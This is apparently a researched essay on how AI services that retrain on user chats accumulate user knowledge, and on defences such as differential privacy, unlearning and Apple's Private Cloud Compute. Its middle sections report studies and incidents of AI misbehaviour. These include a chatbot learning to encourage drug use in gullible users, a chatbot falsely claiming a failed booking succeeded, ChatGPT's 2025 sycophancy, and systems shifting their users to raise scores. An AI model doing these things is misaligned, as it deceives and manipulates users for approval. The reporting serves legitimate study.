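$$I(U; X, A, R) = I(U; X, A) + I(U; R \mid X, A) \le I(U; X, A) + 1.$$

The last term is the user's click, and the rest is the text. Both $x$ and $a$ appear in the formula that updates Tab's weights. If every Tab request in a day ended in a click, the record of those clicks would take up at most 50 megabytes. One billion tokens of text, at up to 16 bits each, can take up 2 gigabytes, and each Composer cycle starts with several billion tokens.

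The weights keep only a small part of the user knowledge in the training data. Most of a user's code is in the input, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models memorize much less when the input contains the detail they have to produce. The risk of memorization is greater if a company uses an answer that the user has corrected by hand as a training target, because the model then learns to produce the user's own words.

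A company could also use people's decisions to accept or reject suggestions, without the text. Jain describes a filter in GitHub's Copilot, which the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022. It scored each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. A filter with so few adjustable numbers can store almost none of anyone's code. Cursor considered this approach but chose to train the whole model instead, because the model already represents the code in much more detail.

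Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, as in ChatGPT, sends the company the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may store the conversation for up to five years and train on it. It first separates the conversation from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats. The conversation itself may still contain details that identify the user.

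### People in general and one person

A model can learn a lot from users without learning much about any one of them. Suppose 10,000 programmers each see one long suggestion and 25% accept. Random variation alone typically moves that share by about 0.43 percentage points, while one programmer's decision moves it by 0.01. A model that learned only the share would know how programmers tend to react to long suggestions, but almost nothing about any one programmer.

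Weights can hold more than averages, and the attack by Kandpal and colleagues worked best on the smallest group of people. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. In a team of 20, one programmer's decision would change the share in the example by five percentage points. A company could go further and train a separate small adapter for each user, which would reduce the group to one person.

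What a model learns about people in general still affects individuals. A model trained on millions of user reactions is better at interpreting a query, even though the query contains the same amount of information about its sender.

### Picking out the users who are easy to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reproduced the retraining loop on a small scale. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to these users, the researchers trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version talked to the next batch.

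In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Two percent of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, and the rest preferred sound advice. By the end of training, the model encouraged the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

A model can score higher by telling users apart. In a hypothetical example, 98% of users like sound advice and dislike encouragement, 2% are the reverse, and each user gives +1 to a reply they like and −1 to one they don't. Giving everyone sound advice averages $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, and giving everyone encouragement averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it likes averages 1. The gain over sound advice for everyone is only 0.04, but training keeps pushing the model toward it.

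Each conversation in this setting had a single reply, so the model had no history to use. It used the user's background in the prompt, which contained hints that the person was gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. The result also held when the researchers left out the hints about gullibility and the two groups differed in some other way.

A reset does not prevent this. The checkpoint contains knowledge about a kind of person, and the current query shows that the user is of that kind. The model can therefore target someone who is using the service for the first time and about whom the company has no record. Removing any one person's data from the training set would hardly change the model's behaviour.

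The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. After training on ratings, the model falsely told users that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, this stopped, but the model began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. With the therapist, mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. The version that targeted only 2% of users scored the same on those tests as the original model.

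The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training does with such users but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects when real people judged answers to factual and coding questions. They also expect ratings from users to be easier to exploit than ratings from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. A user's question, however, gives the model some information about the person who will rate the answer.

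### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI saw a milder version of this with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

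The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. User memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI released the model after its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and went by the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem in live use. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began returning to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

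The model had learned about people in general, since nothing suggests that it had stored anything about particular users. An A/B test was a poor safeguard against this because it measured the same kind of user approval that the training had rewarded. OpenAI could return to the earlier model because it had kept the old checkpoint. It has since said it will treat problems such as sycophancy and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good.

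### Rewards that reach past the episode

The models discussed so far only had to please the user in the current conversation. A model could also gain by changing its users so that later users are easier to please. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems learn to do this. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

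One test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating always lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes only its present reward should always defect, and will average −0.5. Always cooperating averages 0, but an agent will settle on that only if it somehow takes the next round into account. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximize only their present reward, and with a plain learning algorithm the agents almost always defected, as intended.

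The result changed when the researchers trained many agents side by side and added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. An agent that happened to have cooperated in the previous round scored better when the agents were compared, so the outer loop copied it. With large groups of agents, cooperation became common, although no individual agent was learning to optimize for future reward. Agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, ended up cooperating in three of five runs without any outer loop, so a short-term reward is not enough to make a system short-sighted.

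A company that releases checkpoints, compares how users respond and keeps the best one is running an outer loop. If each checkpoint has the same group of users for weeks, the one the company keeps may be the one that changed its users the most. Krueger and colleagues tried a countermeasure called context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that the next agent benefits from what the last one did. For an A/B test, that would mean reassigning users to different versions every day.

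Context swapping nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated news service. There, recommenders with an outer loop became accurate sooner and changed their readers' interests faster and further. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Because the researchers built the simulation so that showing an article always increased interest in its topic, it can't establish how large the effect would be with real readers.

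Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent whose goals stop at the end of each episode. They call it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in observations and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the remaining steps earn nothing. In simplified form, the agent makes two choices at the start of episode $i$:

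$$\hat\nu_i = \arg\max_{\nu}\, w(\nu \mid h_{<i}), \qquad \pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu_i}\Big[\sum_{j} r_{(i,j)}\Big].$$

It first picks the world model $\hat\nu_i$ that is most probable given the history of earlier episodes, $h_{<i}$. Then it picks the plan $\pi_i$ with the highest expected reward in episode $i$ alone. Its rewards for the episode are already fixed by the time its actions can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

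The agent might come to believe that its reward is a number in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could later alter. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode, assuming that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more memory. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably settle on harmless models, but only from some unspecified episode onwards. The algorithm also can't be built because it needs far too much computation.

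Drexler's checkpoint/restart erases what the system learned in an episode, whereas BoMAI, designed by Cohen and colleagues, keeps all of it and cuts off the reward. BoMAI therefore gets steadily better at predicting its operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to offer convincing solutions, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They consider this tolerable because people can discover a bad answer and then return to the agent better prepared.

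Users of a commercial service also aren't confined to a sealed room during an episode. In one setting that Williams and colleagues tested, a user asked whether to try something harmful, did it, and then continued the same conversation. The researchers had arranged for users to enjoy the experience at first, which they admit was unrealistic, so a model that encouraged them got better ratings for its next replies. The setting still shows how a chatbot can gain from an effect in the outside world within a single episode.

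### Which companies train on consumer chats

In late September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all trained on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Meta went further and gave users in the United States no way to opt out. The table also draws on the companies' own rules and on Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?*

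| Service | Default for consumer chats | What opting out doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training on | Chats the user rates |
| Claude | Training on | Chats the user rates or Anthropic flags for safety review |
| Gemini | Training on | Chats on which the user sends feedback |
| Copilot | Training on for typed chats, off for voice | Advertising and general product improvement |
| Grok | Training on, including public posts on X | Past training |
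| Meta AI | Training on | No opt-out in the US; people in the UK and EU can object by form |

Anthropic, the most recent of these companies to change course, did not train on consumer chats until it rewrote its terms in August 2025. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the new rule as training "if you choose to allow us to". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, sees the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company now uses the data unless the user disables the setting. Existing users had to accept or decline by a deadline, but someone who never looks at the setting contributes to training.

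The setting also affects how long Anthropic keeps the chats, which is five years if the user allows training and 30 days otherwise. Over five years, the same chat can go into several generations of models. Anthropic says that it won't use a conversation for future training once the user has deleted it, and that it filters or obscures sensitive data.

Opting out doesn't undo earlier training. According to Engadget, it covers only later chats, so older ones may remain available for new training. The ChatGPT setting also doesn't affect OpenAI's separate controls for training on the full environments in which Codex, its coding agent, works. OpenAI does take steps to reduce the personal information in its training data.

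### Routes around the settings

A user's privacy settings apply to one company, but the user's text can reach others. When a Cursor user with Privacy Mode off chooses another company's model, Cursor may share the prompts with that company, unless the account was created before 15 October 2025. Some of the firms that run models for Cursor may also temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve their own performance.

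Publishing a transcript can make it available to train another company's model. Someone who is pleased with a chatbot's advice about a difficult boss may post the exchange on X. The setting for Grok covers public posts, so by default the exchange becomes available for training Grok, even if it took place in ChatGPT and the user had opted out there. The boss, who may never have used a chatbot, has no setting to change. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its products, which grew out of a notice on how personal data from third parties may enter training.

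A model can also pass on what it knows by writing the training data for another model. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on ideal responses written by people or by "existing models". Suppose a company trains model $A$ on a user's chats, has $A$ write answers $O$ to prompts that have nothing to do with that user, and trains model $B$ on the answers. By the data processing inequality,

$$I(U; \theta_B) \le I(U; O) \le I(U; \theta_A).$$

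Model $B$ can't gain more information about the user from these answers than $A$ had, and it will usually gain much less, because answers to unrelated prompts contain little about any one person. General lessons transfer much better. If $A$ has learned from users' ratings to agree with them, $B$ will learn to agree with people from $A$'s agreeable answers, without ever training on a rating.

The limit also depends on the prompts. If they come from real users, $O$ can repeat what those users typed, and $B$ trains on it directly. If $A$ can read a user's saved memories while it writes, its answer may mention an illness that isn't in the prompt, and $B$ trains on that too.

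## Can differential privacy or later deletion keep retrained models from accumulating user data?

A company that retrains on its users' conversations can limit what the weights keep about each person. It can blur every contribution during training, as differential privacy does, or delete a contribution later and try to undo its effect on the model.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Pan-privacy applies differential privacy to the memory of a running system. In training, the same idea applies to the finished model. Let $D$ be a set of training data and $D'$ the same set without one contributor's data. A training procedure $\mathcal{M}$, which involves some randomness, is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

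$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every such pair, in either order, and every set $S$ of models that training could produce. Whatever model the company ends up with would have been almost as likely without that contributor.

If an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Marta's support chats were in the training data, seeing a model trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. The limit is 88% for an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and 99.97% for an $\varepsilon$ of 8. These figures leave out $\delta$, which is roughly the chance that the limit fails and which companies often set at one in ten billion. They are worst-case limits that hold even if the outsider knows all the other training data, so real attacks usually reveal much less. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and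 Zhang, 2024) describes $\varepsilon$ values below 10 as common in machine learning and values below 1 as strong.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out the usual way to train a model like this:

1. The software draws a random batch of training records. For each record, it computes the change to the weights that would make the model predict that record better.
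2. It measures the size of each change and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit $C$. This step is clipping.
3. It adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and divides by the number of records.
4. It adjusts the weights by the result and starts again with a new batch.

A line such as "Marta's pickup code is 4071" is hard to predict, so without clipping it could change the weights more than many routine lines together. Clipping limits every line to the same maximum effect, and the added noise makes it hard to tell whether this one was in the training data.

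Nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken the differential privacy guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the private data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this property as post-processing invariance. It covers querying the model a million times and training a second model on the first one's answers to unrelated prompts.

### One text or one person

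The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify what counts as one contributor's data. Many researchers protect one record, which for a language model is one stretch of text. That is enough if each person supplies one record, but chatbot users supply many.

In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender wrote two of the 240,173 training emails, and the most prolific wrote 5,049. If training protects each email with an epsilon of $\varepsilon$, the simplest rule gives someone with $k$ emails a guarantee of only $k\varepsilon$. With an epsilon of 1 per email, the median sender's epsilon is 2 and the most prolific sender's is 5,049, which is effectively no protection. Tighter rules exist for this kind of training, but heavy users still get less protection than light ones.

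User-level protection treats everything a person contributed as one unit. The company can cap the number of records per person and add enough noise to hide that many records. It can also average the changes that each person's records would make to the model and clip the average, so that the same limit applies to each person's influence however much they wrote.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 with the first method, using up to ten emails per sender. They measured quality by perplexity. A score of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

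| Epsilon per sender | Perplexity on new emails |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 19.5 |
| 8 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 31.5 |
| 1 | 35.2 |

Averaging per person gave similar results, with a best score of 34.0 at an epsilon of 1. How much privacy worsens the score depends heavily on the data. On a collection of book summaries, where each book counted as one person, the score worsened much less, from 25.6 without privacy to 27.3 at an epsilon of 1.

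### A user who takes part in every update

A guarantee for one training run doesn't limit what a long series of runs can reveal. The simple composition rule adds up the epsilons, so after $k$ updates with the same epsilon, the total is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = k\varepsilon.$$

According to *Differential Privacy for Growing Databases* (2018), a better rule from 2010 reduces the growth to roughly the square root of $k$ in return for a slightly larger delta. In full, this advanced composition rule is

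$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

where $\delta'$ is the extra delta. The rule works because the noise in each update is random. It may make a user's presence look more likely after one update and less likely after the next, and over many updates these errors partly cancel. The first term is this scatter, which grows with the square root of $k$. The second is a steady drift towards the truth, which grows in proportion to $k$, like the lead of right hints over wrong ones in the example of the user with young children.

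The table gives both totals for a user whose data goes into every update, with an epsilon of 0.1 per update and an extra delta of one in a million. The last row covers a year of updates at Cursor's pace of one every five hours.

| Updates | Simple rule | Advanced rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 6.3 |
| 1,752 | about 175 | about 40 |

For fewer than about 35 updates, the simple rule gives the lower total. After 100 updates, the advanced rule still allows the odds of a claim about the user to shift by a factor of about 550. After a year, both totals are too high to limit anything in practice, even though each update meets a strict standard.

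The company could aim for a total epsilon of 2 for the whole year instead. Under the advanced rule, each update could have an epsilon of only about 0.0085, which takes roughly 12 times as much noise. The company could make up for the noise by using more people's data in each update, but it would need a great many users.

### Budgets for a stream of data

Many companies retrain on recent data and ignore the rest. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes Sage, a system built for this practice. Sage divides incoming data into blocks, such as one day's worth, and keeps a separate privacy budget for each. Each model trained on a block adds its epsilon to the block's total, and once the total reaches a ceiling, Sage bars the block from further use. New blocks start at zero, so training can continue indefinitely.

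Suppose a company retrains every week on the last four weeks of data, with an epsilon of 0.5 per model. Each week's block of data goes into four models, so it has a total epsilon of 2 when the company stops using it. Someone who uses the service all year contributes to 52 blocks, so the simple rule gives a bound of 104 for everything they typed.

Lécuyer and colleagues mostly protect single events, such as one click, when they divide the data by time. They consider user-level protection more meaningful but much harder to sustain on a stream. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) describes a compromise that protects everything one user contributes in a period such as a day. *DPI* (2023) gives an example in which protecting single events can hide one visit to one place but not a person's route over time.

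Some companies give each user a privacy budget and reset it after a fixed period. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) calls this very problematic because in the worst case, such as when the company reuses old data, it multiplies the privacy loss by the number of resets. The paper proposes weakening the protection of old data gradually on a known schedule, which allows more accurate results.

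### Noise that cancels

The composition rules above apply to a company that adds fresh noise to every update. Methods for continual release use noise more efficiently. They rely on the model after round $t$ being the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, which means anyone who sees the model sees only a running total. With fresh noise, the total after 1,752 rounds contains 1,752 separate random errors, which together are about $\sqrt{1752} \approx 42$ times as large as the error from one round.

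According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), Dwork and colleagues in 2010 and Chan, Shi and Song in 2011 were the first to study how to publish running totals privately. One solution is tree aggregation. Over eight rounds, the server computes noisy sums for single rounds, pairs, groups of four and all eight. The total after round seven combines the sums for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so it contains three random errors instead of seven.

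Over 1,752 rounds, each update goes into at most 11 sums, and any running total needs at most 10 of them. Because a person can appear in 11 sums instead of one, each sum needs about 3.3 times as much noise to hide them. The error in the total is then at most about 10 times one round's noise, compared with 42 times if each round gets its own independent noise. The company can use that gain to improve the model or lower epsilon.

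Newer methods choose each round's noise so that it partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds. In McMahan and colleagues' version, the server keeps four fading records of past noise and subtracts a portion of them each round. When they used it to train an Indonesian keyboard model over 2,350 rounds, epsilon was 3.93, compared with 9.29 for tree aggregation, and the model predicted the next word slightly more accurately.

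These savings shrink as the same person takes part more often. Someone who takes part once can change the final total by at most $C$, but someone who takes part in all 1,752 rounds could push it in the same direction every time and change it by $1{,}752C$, and rearranging the noise doesn't make that any easier to hide. So continual release slows the growth of epsilon only if the operator also limits how often each user takes part.

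Privacy is also harder to prove when the aim is to hide whether someone took part. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (2026) studies streams that differ by one inserted or deleted entry, and notes that simple continual-release analyses do not directly apply. One extra entry shifts every later entry by one place, so the two streams may differ almost everywhere.

### Google's keyboard

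Google trains the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, on what people type. It uses federated learning, which leaves the text on the phone. In each round, the server sends the current model to several thousand phones. Each phone trains the model on its own text, clips the resulting change and sends back only the clipped change. The server sums the changes, adds noise and updates the model. A timer on each phone keeps it from taking part again for a set period, such as three days.

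According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first Gboard model with a formal differential privacy guarantee was a Spanish model from February 2022. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported more than twenty such models a year later, and a policy requiring a guarantee for all future Gboard language models. By May 2025 Google had replaced every older Gboard model trained by federated learning without a guarantee.

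| Model | Estimated devices | Epsilon at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 1.23 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 2.74 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 4 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 8.19 |
| Spanish, Mexico | 10.0 million | 11.58 |

Larger populations generally allow stronger guarantees, because each phone takes part less often and the server can combine more phones in a round. Mexico is an exception. The guarantees apply to each device, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has less protection than the table suggests.

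The loss in quality was small. When Xu and colleagues replaced neural models that had no privacy guarantee with private ones for English in the US and India and Portuguese in Brazil, the rate at which people picked suggested words changed by between −0.39% and +0.19%. In Germany, where the private model replaced a much simpler one, the rate rose by 8.3%. Starting with training on public web text saved about 1,000 rounds of training on private data.

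These results may not carry over to chatbots. Gboard's models have at most about 6.4 million parameters, while even a small chat model has billions, and phones would struggle to train anything much larger than Gboard's models. Google therefore gets user knowledge into its larger models indirectly. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how a large model writes artificial typing data, and small models trained privately on users' text help estimate which examples are most realistic. Google then gives those examples more weight when it fine-tunes the model that proofreads users' text.

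Each published guarantee covers one model, but the same phone may help to train several. Google also reports its guarantees in another measure, $\rho$, which can be added across models. Four models for Spanish in Spain have values of 0.81, 0.35, 0.89 and 0.20, a total of 2.25. For a phone that took part as often as Google allowed in all four, a standard conversion gives a loose upper limit of about 17 for epsilon. This shows how information about a user could still accumulate across successive models, even if each release has its own guarantee.

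### VaultGemma and medical chats

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles as an earlier Google model. Its guarantee, an epsilon of at most 2, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. The simple rule for a group of sequences is to multiply epsilon by their number, so the bound for a blogger whose posts fill 100 sequences is 200. Two copies of the same sequence also count separately.

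Hiding one sequence took noise of only about 0.6 times the most that the sequence could contribute, measured in any single direction. But for the model to learn well despite the noise, each training step had to combine about 518,000 sequences. The trained model was roughly as good as a non-private model from five years earlier.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
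|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3's newer design and training method may explain some of the gap. To test for memorization, Google's researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million pieces of its training data. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model did so at a detectable rate.

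Most companies that train with differential privacy use it only in fine-tuning, and *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security. Private fine-tuning doesn't erase anything the model memorized from its original training data.

*PrivMedChat* (2026) applies differential privacy to every stage of training a chatbot on doctor-patient conversations: fine-tuning on the dialogues, training a reward model to prefer the doctor's reply to a rejected one, and reinforcement learning with that reward. The guarantee doesn't cover what the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already learned. PrivMedChat is a research system, and no major provider appears to publish a comparable guarantee for a chatbot in general use.

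### What the model still learns

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn about any one person but, by design, still lets it learn about people in general. In the example of 10,000 programmers, 25% of whom accept a long suggestion, a company could publish the number of acceptances with an epsilon of 0.1. The noise would typically shift that number by about 14 people, or 0.14 percentage points. Chance differences between one group of 10,000 programmers and another are three times as large. The company would lose almost no accuracy while keeping each programmer's decision hidden.

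The same arithmetic applies to the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Among 10,000 users they would number 200, too many for noise of about 14 to hide, so a model could still learn to target them. The noise would hide a group of ten. In a team of 20, it would hide everything worth learning, so private training suits services with millions of users but not a separate model for each organization.

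Differential privacy therefore helps protect users' privacy, but it doesn't produce what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, a solver that knows little about humans. Most of what a solver would need to know to win approval for bad work is general, such as which errors reviewers tend to miss and which tone they trust. A checkpoint trained with differential privacy can contain all of this knowledge, and every reset to that checkpoint restores it.

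Differentially private training also doesn't protect what a user types after training. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with epsilons of 2, 4 and 8, then letting an observer read the model's internal values while it processed new texts. At every setting, the observer always matched the values to the right text among 1,500.

### Starting again from a clean base

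Instead of adding noise, a company can let old data expire. In the usual loop, each model starts from the previous one, so its weights may retain something from every earlier round. The company could instead go back to the same base model $\theta_0$ each time and train it only on recent data. With a window of four weeks,

$$\theta_{g+1} = \text{train}(\theta_0,\; D_{g-3}, D_{g-2}, D_{g-1}, D_g).$$

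If the base contains nothing about a user, then

$$I(U;\theta_{g+1}) \le I(U; D_{g-3},\dots,D_g),$$

and the limit no longer grows with the years. At one faint hint a day, four weeks supply 28 hints. Even if training preserved them all, a solver could guess whether the user has children with about 70% accuracy, compared with 98% after 401 hints. A deleted message disappears from the next model the company trains, provided the company also removes it from the stored data.

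Information can still outlast the window because people respond to earlier models' answers, and their responses become new training data. If January's model learned to flatter, February's users may approve of its flattering answers, and March's model can learn to flatter from those answers after the January data has expired. Personal details are less likely to survive this way.

The window limits what the solver can accumulate, but someone who saved every released model still has access to whatever each one retained, which may go back years. Starting from the clean base also takes more computation. At Cursor's pace, a 30-day window contains 144 five-hour batches of data, so each new model would have to train on 144 times as much data as an update that continues from the last one.

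### Retraining one part

If someone asks a company to delete their data, the surest way to remove it from a model is to retrain the model without it. Sharded retraining, a method called SISA that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the computation this takes. The company splits its data into, say, ten parts (shards) and trains a separate model on each. To answer a query, it combines the ten models' outputs, for example by a vote. When someone requests deletion, the company has to retrain only the model whose shard contained the data. It also saves checkpoints during training, so it can restart from one saved before the deleted data was used.

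No trace of the record remains in the new weights, because no surviving model ever trained on it. The approach works best if the company keeps all of one person's data in the same shard. If a user's chats are spread across all ten shards, one deletion request requires retraining all ten models. Even with one shard per person, requests from ten people in randomly chosen shards will on average affect six or seven of the ten models.

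Splitting the data has drawbacks even if nobody asks for a deletion. Each model learns from only a tenth of the data, and the service has to run ten models for every answer. That may be acceptable for a small classifier, but it would be very expensive for a large chatbot.

### Unlearning and its tests

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the existing model's weights until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. This takes much less computation, but it is hard to tell whether the information is gone or only harder to extract.

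*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, good scores on standard tests don't show that a model can no longer provide deleted information. A model may pass those tests and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question, sets up a role-play or uses another trick. Researchers also tend to test their own methods under their own conditions, so the reported scores may not be comparable.

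Other tests train the model further after unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger in which an attacker did this and recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge. The paper concludes that current methods hide knowledge without removing it from the weights.

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, combines three kinds of attack: giving hints in the prompt, retraining the model on data like the deleted data, and retraining it on different but related data. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try hints, but retraining requires the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Unlearning may therefore keep casual questions from revealing a deleted user's data but fail against someone who has downloaded the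 model.

A company that keeps retraining its model may bring the information back. In an experiment by Zhang and Mireshghallah, reinforcement learning on unrelated facts did this with the Enron addresses. If unlearning only hides a user's data, an ordinary update could also restore it, so the company would have to test for the data again after every update.

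## How can outsiders check that a service keeps no user data?

A company can test its own models for data it has tried to remove, but users can't examine the company's servers. When a service promises to keep nothing, they have little evidence to check that promise against except the service's answers.

The answers reveal almost nothing about what the operator stores. Suppose a service resets its solver properly, and let $K$ be 1 if the operator also saves a copy of every query and 0 if it doesn't. The answer $a_n = f(s_0, q_n)$ is the same either way, so

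$$I(K; A_1,\dots,A_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_n) = 0.$$

No number of test queries can prove that an operator deletes user data, because one that logs everything can give the same replies. A test detects stored data only if the data comes back in a reply, as when ChatGPT answered questions about facts that researchers had deleted 48 hours earlier.

An AI service has to read a question to answer it, so it can't protect users the way messaging apps do with end-to-end encryption, where the company passes on text that it can't read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 account of a system the company built for this problem, lists what can go wrong. A new version of the software may start logging prompts by accident. Engineers tracing a fault may save thousands of requests. Administrators can usually type commands on a running server through a remote shell, and may accidentally copy users' data while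 making an emergency backup. Criminals try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access. Even if a company publishes its code, a phone or browser usually can't confirm that the server is running it.

### The usual exceptions

Promises to delete data also tend to have exceptions, and some copies survive without anyone planning it.

- Providers keep recent prompts in abuse-monitoring logs to look for misuse. OpenAI's logs for developers can hold customers' content for up to 30 days by default, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*.
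- A backup from before a user's deletion request may still contain the deleted chat.
- When a program crashes, it may save part of its memory in a report, including the prompt it was processing.
- Staff may review flagged content. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with its strictest privacy terms, because the law requires it to report such material.
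- A court can order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. Lawyers call this a legal hold.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's first requirement for the service is "stateless computation on personal user data". The servers may use a request only to answer it, nobody but the user may see it, and nothing may remain after the reply, even for debugging. The other requirements are meant to make this checkable. Technical measures must enforce the guarantees, staff must have no special access to running servers, attackers must not be able to single out one person's requests, and outside researchers must be able to verify the whole system.

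A request goes through these steps:

1. The device asks for servers, which Apple calls nodes. A load balancer, which spreads requests across the nodes, offers a small subset without knowing who is asking.
2. The device checks each node's attestation, a statement signed with a key held in the node's security chip. It contains measurements, which are hashes of the software on the node. The device compares them with a public log of Apple's software releases.
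3. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only those nodes can read it. The load balancer has no key.
4. The request passes through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's internet address but can't read the request. The node can read the request but doesn't receive the address.
5. The node decrypts the request, the model answers it, and the software deletes it.

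The last step depends on software. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that a cryptographic protocol alone can't force a node to forget a request. Apple has added some protection in case deletion fails. Each time a node restarts, its security chip creates a new random key for the data disk and doesn't save it, so any earlier data left on the disk becomes unreadable. The software also regularly recycles the memory it uses for requests. The nodes have no remote shell or general-purpose logging, and only a fixed set of audited logs and metrics can leave them.

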